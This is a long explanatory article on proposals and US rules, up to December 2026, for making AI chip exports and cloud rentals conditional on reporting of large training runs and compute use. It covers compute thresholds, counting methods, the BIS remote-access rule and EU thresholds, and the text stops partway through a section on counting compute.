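# Reporting of AI training runs and compute use as a condition of chip and cloud sales

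## What a training-run report is and why it would be tied to chip sales

A training-run report is a notice to an authority that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer plans, is running or has finished a very large computation of the kind that produces a new model. Several researchers, and at least one AI executive, have proposed making access to AI chips depend on such reports or similar commitments. A company or country could then buy large numbers of chips, or rent large amounts of computing from a cloud company, only if it told the authority about its largest runs and how it used the chips. The buyer or renter is the recipient, and the chip maker, server seller or cloud company is the supplier.

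The idea combines export licensing with reporting of AI training runs. Governments have long licensed exports of sensitive goods. The US Commerce Department drafted a rule under a 2023 executive order on AI that would have required US companies to report their large training runs, but it never finalised the rule.

### Training, serving and the size of a run

Current AI models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, software feeds the network large amounts of text, images or other data and gradually changes the parameters to improve its output. This takes days to months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of developing a model that uses the most computing power, or "compute". Developers usually follow the main run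 with smaller training runs that adjust the resulting model.

During inference, when a model is serving users, it processes requests as they arrive and its parameters stay fixed. One request needs very little compute, but a popular model runs in many copies at once, so the total can be large. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so regulators can't tell from a chip count which one the chips are doing.

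Training requires more communication between chips than serving does. In a big training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange corrections to its parameters, so they sit in a cluster, a group of chips joined by a fast network. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could still answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently join a large run. They also warn that improvements in distributed training may let several modest sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out a large run together.

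The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, or FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Four quantities determine the total:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip (FLOP per second) × utilisation × seconds

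Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

A hypothetical data centre outside the United States has 50,000 chips of the same class as the H100, a widely used AI chip from the US company Nvidia. A local company owns the site, trains its own models there and rents the spare capacity to other firms. One H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training, so the site's peak is 5 × 10¹⁹. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, the site delivers 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A training run the size of GPT-4's would occupy it for less than 12 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny, would take 58 days.

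Export rules limit the capacity of chips rather than the work done on them, so they use a different measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, and the example data centre has a total of about 800 million.

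### Holdings, use and runs

An authority that wants to know what happens at the example data centre could ask for three quite different documents.

A chip-holding report is an inventory. It would list, say, 50,000 chips with their models, serial numbers and location, and it would change only when chips arrived, left or broke. A US programme for pre-approved foreign data centres required operators to keep inventory logs and file reports twice a year (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

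A compute-use report covers all jobs, small and large, over a set period. The example data centre has 108 million chip-hours available over 90 days. Its owner might declare 75.6 million for training, 25 million for serving customers and 7.4 million for idle time and repairs.

A training-run report covers one computation. Suppose the 75.6 million chip-hours all went to training a single model, on 35,000 chips running for the whole 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would use about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the owner would have to report it under a threshold of 10²⁶.

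The run report bears most directly on powerful models, but by itself it is the easiest to falsify by omission, since an authority that receives one run report cannot tell whether there was a second run. Yonadav Shavit, who set out an early scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs, concluded that confidence in a developer's reports requires a directory of who owns the chips. *OHGOOD*, a forum post proposing a body to keep track of AI chips, starts from that directory. Once the authority knows an owner's holdings, it can add up the declared uses and check whether the remaining chip-hours would suffice for a hidden run, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. In the example, 32.4 million chip-hours lie outside the declared run. If the owner had lied about all of them, they could have been used to train a model with about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold but more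 than twice the compute used to train GPT-4.

### Why chips are the point of control

Anyone who has data, algorithms or a finished model can copy them at almost no cost, whereas chips have to be manufactured, shipped and plugged in. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on this contrast and name four properties. Large runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips from a user in a way that nobody can withhold an idea. People can measure and report compute. Finally, very few firms make the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, attributes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips to a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Belfield compares this with nuclear trade, where each controlled item has between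 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three.

Governments that host those firms use the bargaining power that concentration gives them over buyers everywhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China in return for giving the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. Terms can also apply after the sale. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a BIS rule of November 2026 places duties on companies that hold the hardware after export, including companies outside the United States.

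The argument for attaching a report to the sale is mostly about timing. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observe that once a chip has left the country, the seller's government cannot take it back or control its end use. A cloud company is better placed because it already counts chip-hours to bill its customers, can convert them into total operations, and can cut a customer off. A reporting condition on a chip sale is meant to obtain, through the buyer's promise, some of the information that a cloud company already has. Existing export controls assume that someone can check end use after the sale, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that they provide no means of doing so.

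A promise to report can be broken, and the United Nations brief warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. The approach also assumes that more compute will keep producing more capable models. Belfield concedes that the case for it would weaken if that trend stopped, or if better algorithms or distributed training made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

### What the reports are for

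Proposals most often cite early warning as the purpose of reporting. A frontier run, one at least as large as any before it, ties up much of a developer's computing power for months. An authority told of it at the start can ask about security and safety tests before the model exists. Belfield writes that without reports, governments learned of new models when companies announced them or chose to give notice. Belfield also expects the burden to be light, because only a few companies can do frontier runs, and each does one or two a year.

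Another purpose of the reports is to check that chips are not serving barred users. A company that cannot lawfully buy advanced US chips can rent time on them in a third country, and BIS aimed its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), at this practice. Exporters now need a licence when they know that a data centre in any country will provide a large volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million aggregate TPP. That is roughly 750 H100s, or 1.5 per cent of the example data centre.

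A training-run report would be a poor way to enforce that line. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a barred customer could stay far above the licensing line and never trigger a run report. Compute-use reports broken down by customer would work better. They would also help in applying the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for online shops and social media, because that requires knowing what the chips are being used for.

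Reports could also serve as evidence for a later international agreement to limit or pace training. Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China each needing to verify the other's conduct. They propose locating the AI chips, setting aside sites too small to matter, and then showing that the remaining sites had too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run. They argue that export controls help because concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must take part. The draft treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires each state to report any run above a monitored threshold before it begins, and inspectors at the site must approve the run. Smaller runs need neither a report nor approval. Such treaties are still at an early stage. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares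 eight proposals, and only four give a figure for any threshold.

### Who has proposed a condition

The earliest version was general. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection, called on the United States to sell its most advanced chips only to buyers that accept minimum standards, according to Egan and Heim. That year Egan and Heim themselves proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent compute above a threshold, report those matching a high-risk profile to the US government, and refuse service to entities of concern. The duty to report would fall on the supplier, which knows how much compute a customer uses but not necessarily what the customer is making.

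Sastry and colleagues list options that include an international chip registry and mandatory reporting of training compute by developers and cloud companies. They do not make either a condition of sale, and they say they disagree among themselves about which options would be desirable.

Belfield's proposal comes closest to the full condition. Companies would notify their government before a frontier run, and auditors of the largest data centres would receive continuing, anonymised usage reports. A company that refused would not be allowed to accumulate the chips needed for a frontier run. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify national regimes, and a state without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Belfield presents this as a process that would take years or decades.

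*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes worldwide export controls on AI chips, with reporting on end users and end uses, inspections of major buyers, and penalties for buyers that fail to report usage. The reports would cover how chips are used, but the proposal does not explicitly require notice of each training run.

Other proposals attach conditions to chips without requiring reports on training. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in 2026, would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours wider market access in exchange for verification features built into the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald set out ten checks that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could carry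 out, and consider them feasible within about a year. Six of the checks concern where the chips are, two who the customer is and two how the chips are used, but none is a training-run report.

### What is in force in December 2026

No known rule in force makes a chip sale depend on training-run reports. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule, the most recent one to check, lists licence requirements, customer checks and a reporting requirement for certain shipments to US-headquartered companies in five countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the reporting duty to the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips, and the duty concerns the transaction.

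In January, the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, published conditions on chip sales to China. They include a cap on volume, customer screening by the recipient and laboratory testing of each shipment.

The nearest US precedent was a clause headed "Advanced AI Training" in the programme for pre-approved data centres, which restricted what approved companies could do without authorisation. CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces customs regulations, still carried the clause in August 2026, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that the November rule abolished the programme.

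A duty to report training is harder to rule out in individual licences and government-to-government deals, because their detailed terms are often confidential. According to Mondaq, the 2025 agreements to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia carried strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of end users. Such requirements could include a duty to report training that appears in no published rule.

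## Attaching a reporting duty to a chip or cloud sale

A government that wants reports on training needs a legal power over the company that holds the information, or over something that company wants to buy. Since 2023 the United States has used or proposed five ways to obtain such reports: a survey power over its own companies, a duty on cloud companies, the terms of export licences and exemptions, a supplier's duty to know its customer, and assurances from other governments. They differ in who files the report and in the consequences of refusing.

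### A survey of domestic developers

The United States came closest to requiring regular reports on training runs by using its power over domestic companies. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from two groups. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to pose a serious security risk, had to report their current and planned training, how they protected the training process against theft and sabotage, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model on it.

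Until the department wrote its own definitions, the order set the reporting threshold for a model at 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. If the example data centre from the previous section had been in the United States, its owner would have had to report the 90-day run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but not the cluster, because its peak of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second was below the threshold.

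An executive order instructs officials and can bind private companies only where a statute allows. Section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry towards military needs. Section 705 of the Act authorises the president to require reports and records needed to administer it, and BIS had used that power for years to survey the suppliers of the armed forces. The order connected AI to the Act by citing the need for a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI, including for national defence. Critics replied that Congress had written the Act to secure production, not to supervise a civilian technology. Like most of the Act, section 705 expires unless Congress renews it every few years.

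On 29 January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had already used this power to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, above all on their safety tests. BIS later described this survey as a pilot, and in September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule. Under the proposal, a US company would have to notify BIS in any quarter in which it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After a notice, the company would also have to file in each of the next seven quarters, even if it had nothing new to declare. These repeat filings would make concealment riskier, because a company hiding a second run would have to sign a false statement instead of staying silent.

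The duty would have covered US citizens and residents, companies organised under US law with their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. A Malaysian company training a model in Malaysia on American chips would not have had to report. The Act also did not let the government cut off anyone's chips. A company that wilfully refused to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000, which is small for a firm spending billions on computing, and an individual could face up to a year in prison.

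President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. BIS never finalised the proposed rule. The revocation did not change the statute, so a later president could restart the surveys without new legislation if section 705 were still in force.

### A duty on cloud companies

The nearest precedent for foreign recipients is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024. It would have required US cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large AI models on the companies' computers.

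Its legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, in this case over malicious hacking from abroad. An order President Trump signed in January 2021 had already used this authority to call for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 added the training reports.

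Once a US cloud company knew that a foreign customer had made a deal that led, or could lead, to the training of a covered model, it would have had 15 days to report to the department. Many customers rent through foreign resellers of US cloud capacity. In those cases, the reseller would have had 15 days to report to the US company, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the deal. The report had to identify the customer, including its address, means of payment and internet addresses. It also had to give the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and finish, and type of AI chip, and describe the customer's security practices, including how it protected the model's parameters.

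A covered model was a large model that could help with hacking, for example by finding software flaws or automating fraudulent messages. The proposal left the technical cut-off to a later notice. In the meantime, the executive order's test required a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

Refusing to provide information would have had commercial consequences that the domestic survey lacked. A US cloud company could not have continued to supply a reseller that failed to report. It would also have needed procedures for refusing a customer whose identity it could not verify, or for closing that customer's account, so customers would in effect have had to provide information to get computing. The department could also have ordered restrictions on particular customers or customers from particular countries.

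The duty would still not have covered the example data centre, because its local owner buys American chips outright and rents them out as a non-American company. It applied only to US cloud companies and resellers of their services. It also depended on the cloud company knowing what the customer was doing, but a company that sells raw computing can often see how busy the chips are without seeing the model. The department never finalised the proposal. The instruction to report training ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, although the 2021 order on identity checks remained in force.

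### Terms of a licence or exemption

Export law offers more direct leverage over a foreign buyer. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and breaking them breaches the export rules. It can also write an exemption that allows shipments without a licence if the parties meet stated terms. Exemptions are partly self-enforcing, because if a recipient refuses to file a required report, the exporter needs a licence before the next shipment.

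BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) used this kind of exchange. Once BIS had vetted a foreign data centre, suppliers could send it advanced chips without applying for a licence each time. The stated aim was quick and reliable supply. In return, the operator's obligations included the inventory logs and twice-yearly reports mentioned in the previous section.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, extended the scheme worldwide. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country but exempted many shipments. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies in the United States and 18 allied countries could receive chips without a licence, as could any buyer of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. The rule also divided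 data centre approvals into two classes. A national approval covered specified locations up to a specified scale. A universal approval, open to companies from the United States and certain allies, let the holder build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries if it kept at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

A company with universal approval had to tell BIS 60 days before it moved chips between countries under that approval, and had to give notice of any data centre planned in a country it had not named before. BIS could then demand a licence or add conditions. Training-run proposals call for similar notice, which gives the authority time to object before an event happens, but here the event was a movement of chips rather than a training run. Under the programme's clause on advanced AI training, a company had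 to tell BIS about a run only when it asked permission for something the clause restricted.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

The conditions on chips for China are in force. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January 2026, made it possible to get licences to sell certain chips to Chinese buyers, including Nvidia's H200, which is closely related to the H100. The exporter has to show BIS that its sales of the product to China will not exceed half of its US volume, and that making the chips for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better products for American users. The recipient has to show adequate security procedures and check its own customers, so that nobody gains unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory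 in the United States has to test the chips and confirm their performance before export. An exporter that cannot show all this loses the favourable review.

The recipient's checks are the part of the rule most like a reporting duty, but they concern who logs in. The published conditions don't require a Chinese buyer to disclose what it trains or how large the run is. The rule imposes closer checks on the hardware than any of the 2024 proposals did, but it requires less information about how the hardware is used.

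Early in 2026 the Commerce Department also drafted a broader rule for chip exports that would have required recipients to disclose their business activities and accept site visits. The disclosure requirement could have covered AI training, depending on how the department defined it. The department withdrew the draft in March without publishing a proposal, so no official definition exists.

### Knowing the customer's customer

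The newest US instrument, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires the supplier to collect information. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS (2026) announced it as a rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

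The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country when the supplier knows that the data centre will give restricted companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The list has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to investigate.

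Morrison Foerster explains that the count of 12 million adds up "linked data centers", sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unit. The count includes access through intermediaries. It also covers a customer that trains or supplies models for a restricted company, even if the restricted company never uses the chips itself. The rule has no minimum share of US content, so it also applies to foreign-made servers that contain American chips.

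#### What the supplier has to find out

A supplier must ask whether the data centre's customers are restricted companies and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that any later switch to the restricted use will need BIS authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. An operator that later changes its customers therefore cannot claim it did not know the rules.

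If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that red flag before going ahead. Katten puts it more strongly, saying the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Since knowledge triggers the licence requirement, a data centre that stays silent can lose its licence-free supply without BIS having to prove anything about its customers. A training-report condition could work the same way, treating a refusal to report like a refusal to name customers.

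Suppose the example data centre wants 10,000 more H100s. It rents 600 of its current chips to a Chinese online shop and 200 to a Singaporean reseller whose only client is a laboratory in Beijing. Those 800 chips total about 12.8 million TPP, so the new shipment needs a licence. If the reseller refuses to name its client, the supplier cannot clear the order until it learns who the client is. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give operators the right to this information, so a data centre that is willing to comply could be unable to provide it.

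If the online shop uses its 600 chips only to suggest products, the exemption for recommender systems may take them out of the count. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's alert, anyone using this exemption has to report it to BIS. Of the rules in force, this comes closest to requiring a report on what chips are doing, but it covers only one harmless use, and the available descriptions do not mention any measurement of the work.

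#### Changes of use and the 90-day deadline

The duty still applies to the chips after the sale. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must obtain a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

Data centres that already provided such access when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS was more lenient in its May 2026 guidance on supplying chips to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5* (2026) reports that legitimate data-centre operators could then keep using the chips they had until further notice. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear which existing arrangements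 qualify for the 90 days, and lawyers at Morrison Foerster ask how the deadline applies to recommender systems.

#### Monthly reports in five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add countries. Companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt if monthly reports are filed.

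The published summaries disagree about who must report. Katten's says the US-headquartered recipient must, while Morrison Foerster's, which is more specific, says the supplier must. A supplier would therefore be unwise to rely on its customer to file. BIS has posted filing instructions but warns that they may change. Whoever files, the report covers shipments that rely on the exclusion. It gives BIS a running record of chips entering five countries under American ownership, which could later help an authority check a training declaration against a stock of chips.

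#### How far this falls short of training-run reporting

In the rule's preamble, BIS says it wants to deny restricted companies the computing power to "train advanced SI models". The rule's threshold is based on capacity, at about 750 H100s, regardless of what the chips run or for how long. In 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, a customer just below the threshold could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, without anyone applying for a licence. Above the threshold, the duty applies equally to a company training a model and one answering customer questions.

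The nationality test leaves a larger gap. If the example data centre's owner has no restricted customers, section 744.24 does not require it to tell anyone that it is training a model of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same is true of a run ten times as large, because the amount of computing matters only when a restricted company is involved.

Data centres also give information about their customers to suppliers, who keep the records, so it does not go directly to an authority seeking early warning. BIS sees the records if it investigates or if someone applies for a licence, and the duty to know one's customer does not require regular reports on training. When someone applies for a licence, BIS can ask about a planned run and attach a reporting condition, but the published rule does not require it to.

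The rule also does not apply to chips that stay in the United States, because it requires a licence only for exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Renting chips in a Virginia data centre to a Chinese company therefore needs no licence unless another control applies. The January 2024 cloud proposal would have covered that customer.

Still, section 744.24 has three features that a reporting condition would need: a duty that survives resale, a method of adding up computing across sites, and a consequence for not providing information. A reporting condition could keep these features, replace the nationality test with a compute threshold, and require periodic reports to BIS instead of records kept by the supplier.

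### Does BIS have power over remote access?

Much of the November rule depends on the legal claim that export rules cover remote computing services, a claim BIS long denied. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud service fell outside those rules, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. BIS reasoned that when a company rents out computing, it sends the customer results while the chips and software stay where they are, so the company exports nothing.

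Critics of the rule cite this history and also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, and the House of Representatives did so by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). In WilmerHale's analysis, BIS apparently thought it needed a new statute and then acted without one. On this view, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the export rules, covers goods, software and technology, but not a service performed abroad by a foreign company.

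BIS's better argument is that the rule still regulates chips. Governments have long restricted exports when the seller knows that the buyer plans a forbidden use, and renting to a restricted company can be such a use. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the licence requirement for sales to those same companies. For chips already installed abroad, the argument relies on the export rules' definition of a transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. A data centre in Jakarta can therefore "transfer" chips by taking on a new customer, even if the chips don't move. Someone who accepts that definition can at least partly reconcile the new rule with the 2009 opinion. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* likewise concludes that the rule narrows the old position considerably but does not, on its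 face, overturn it entirely.

BIS made its position harder to defend by also claiming that renting chips abroad to Chinese companies has been unlawful since October 2023, when it barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 text did not expressly include computing as a service, and that companies built data centres in Southeast Asia on the understanding that it did not. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the campaign for the Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly be needed if these rentals were already unlawful.

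BIS's argument is therefore fairly strong for new shipments, weaker for a change of customer at an existing site, and weakest for conduct before November 2026. A court may take some time to settle the question. The 2018 Act exempts what BIS does under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal rule, so a company would have to argue that BIS exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

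This dispute would affect only some versions of a training-report duty. BIS could make the duty a condition of a new export licence under settled powers, because it may refuse the licence. Imposing the same duty on every foreign data centre that rents out American chips would depend on the contested reading. Congress could remove the doubt by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, or a president could use emergency powers again, as the 2024 cloud proposal did for American providers.

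### Assurances between governments

The remaining way to attach a reporting duty is through a promise from the recipient's government. That government can compel companies on its own territory to report, so BIS avoids an argument over how far US law extends. If the government breaks its promise, the United States can restrict supplies to the whole country.

The Diffusion Rule made this trade explicit. Most countries outside the allied group had a national allocation of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, and the White House offered to double it for governments that signed arrangements on export controls and technology security. The example data centre, at about 800 million TPP, would have used up an ordinary allocation, so a government hoping to host a second site would have had good reason to sign.

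After the rule collapsed, the United States turned to individual deals. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes a growing use of export controls as a tool of foreign policy, whereas earlier administrations treated them mainly as a security measure. The terms can change after such a deal, as they did for the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026, a year after the UAE's agreement on chip sales, BIS announced in its *News and Updates* that advanced chips could go to the country without a licence, as the UAE reaffirmed its investment commitments. By November, according to Holland & Knight, a licence was required again, except for transactions involving only certain pre-approved entities. The approved entities' reporting duties are not public, including whether any of them concern training.

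The November rule also puts pressure on governments that have signed no agreement. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system. Malaysia, one of the five high-risk countries, announced its disclosure plan for data centres the same month. Such threats can lead governments to adopt reporting rules without a treaty, but each government then decides what to collect and how much to share with Washington.

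### The instruments compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Restricted company" has the meaning it has in section 744.24.

| Instrument | Status | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2, and the January 2024 survey | Revoked January 2025 | US developers and cluster owners, to Commerce | Model above 10²⁶ operations, or cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | Training plans, security, control of parameters, safety tests; cluster location and size |
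| BIS proposed reporting rule, September 2024 | Never finalised | US companies, to BIS each quarter | Run or cluster above the same lines, past or planned within six months | Notice, then answers to BIS's questions |
| Cloud reporting proposal, January 2024 | Never finalised | US cloud companies, to Commerce; foreign resellers, through them | Foreign customer's training of a large model that could aid hacking | Customer's identity; size, dates, chips and security of the run |
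| Diffusion Rule terms for approved data centres, January 2025 | Not enforced; rescinded November 2026 | Approved companies, to BIS | Approved status; 60 days before moving chips between countries | Chip inventories, transfers and new sites |
| Conditions on chips for China, January 2026 | In force | Exporter, to BIS | Licence application | Volume, recipient's security and customer checks, laboratory results |
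| Draft chip-export rule, early 2026 | Withdrawn March 2026 | Recipients | No published text | Business activities; site visits |
| Section 744.24, November 2026 | In force | Data centre, to its supplier; licence applicant, to BIS | More than 12 million aggregate TPP for restricted companies | Customers' ownership and control; licence application above the line |
| Five-country exclusion, November 2026 | In force | Exporter or other supplier, to BIS monthly (the recipient, in Katten's account) | Shipment to a US-headquartered company without a licence | Shipments under the exclusion |
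| Arrangement with the United Arab Emirates | In force, with terms revised in 2026 | Selected users; recipient of the reports not public | Approved status | Security and reporting terms, details not public |

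## Setting the threshold and counting compute against it

Each training-related instrument in the previous section sets a threshold that determines who has to report. Governments have counted three things: the total operations in a training run, the operations per second that a cluster could perform, and the aggregate TPP that a data centre makes available to certain customers. A recipient can be far above one threshold and far below another. Two engineers can also count the same run in good faith and reach totals that differ by a third, so a designer has to specify the counting rules along with the threshold.

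### Lines for a run and lines for a cluster

US rules and proposals set the threshold for a training run at 10²⁶ operations. In its 2024 reporting proposal, BIS noted that this figure exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters (Federal Register, 2024). The Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, applied the same figure to trained models. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that exporters would have needed permission to send such models' parameters to many countries. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶.

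Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, and BIS planned a separate survey for them. These models are far smaller than general language models, and their subject matter is closer to weapons.

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. Under Article 51 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the law presumes that a general-purpose model above this total has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, the developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply to models on the EU market, wherever the chips came from.

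A lower European threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission (2025) based it on existing models with about one billion parameters. Its guidelines list eight, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

BIS's proposed threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second of theoretical maximum performance, and it applied only to machines joined by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. The machines only had to be "transitively connected", meaning that if machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, then A and C belonged to the same cluster even without a direct link. The executive order had used a network speed of 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS left out the single-site limit, so two buildings with a fast enough link between them could have formed one cluster.

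The next table shows how long two groups of H100s would take to reach each training-run threshold at 40 per cent utilisation. The larger group is the example data centre. The smaller is roughly the amount of computing a data centre may now provide to restricted companies before its supplier needs a licence.

| Total operations | Where the line appears | 50,000 H100s | 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
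| 10²³ | US line for biological-sequence models; EU sign of a general-purpose model | 84 minutes | 4 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of high impact capabilities | 6 days | 13 months |
| 10²⁶ | Executive Order 14110, BIS proposal, Diffusion Rule, California | About 58 days | 10.7 years |

### Counting from chips, or from the model

The Commission accepts two ways of counting compute. The hardware-based approach uses the formula from the opening section: chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

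If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, the developer uses a weighted average of their peak speeds.

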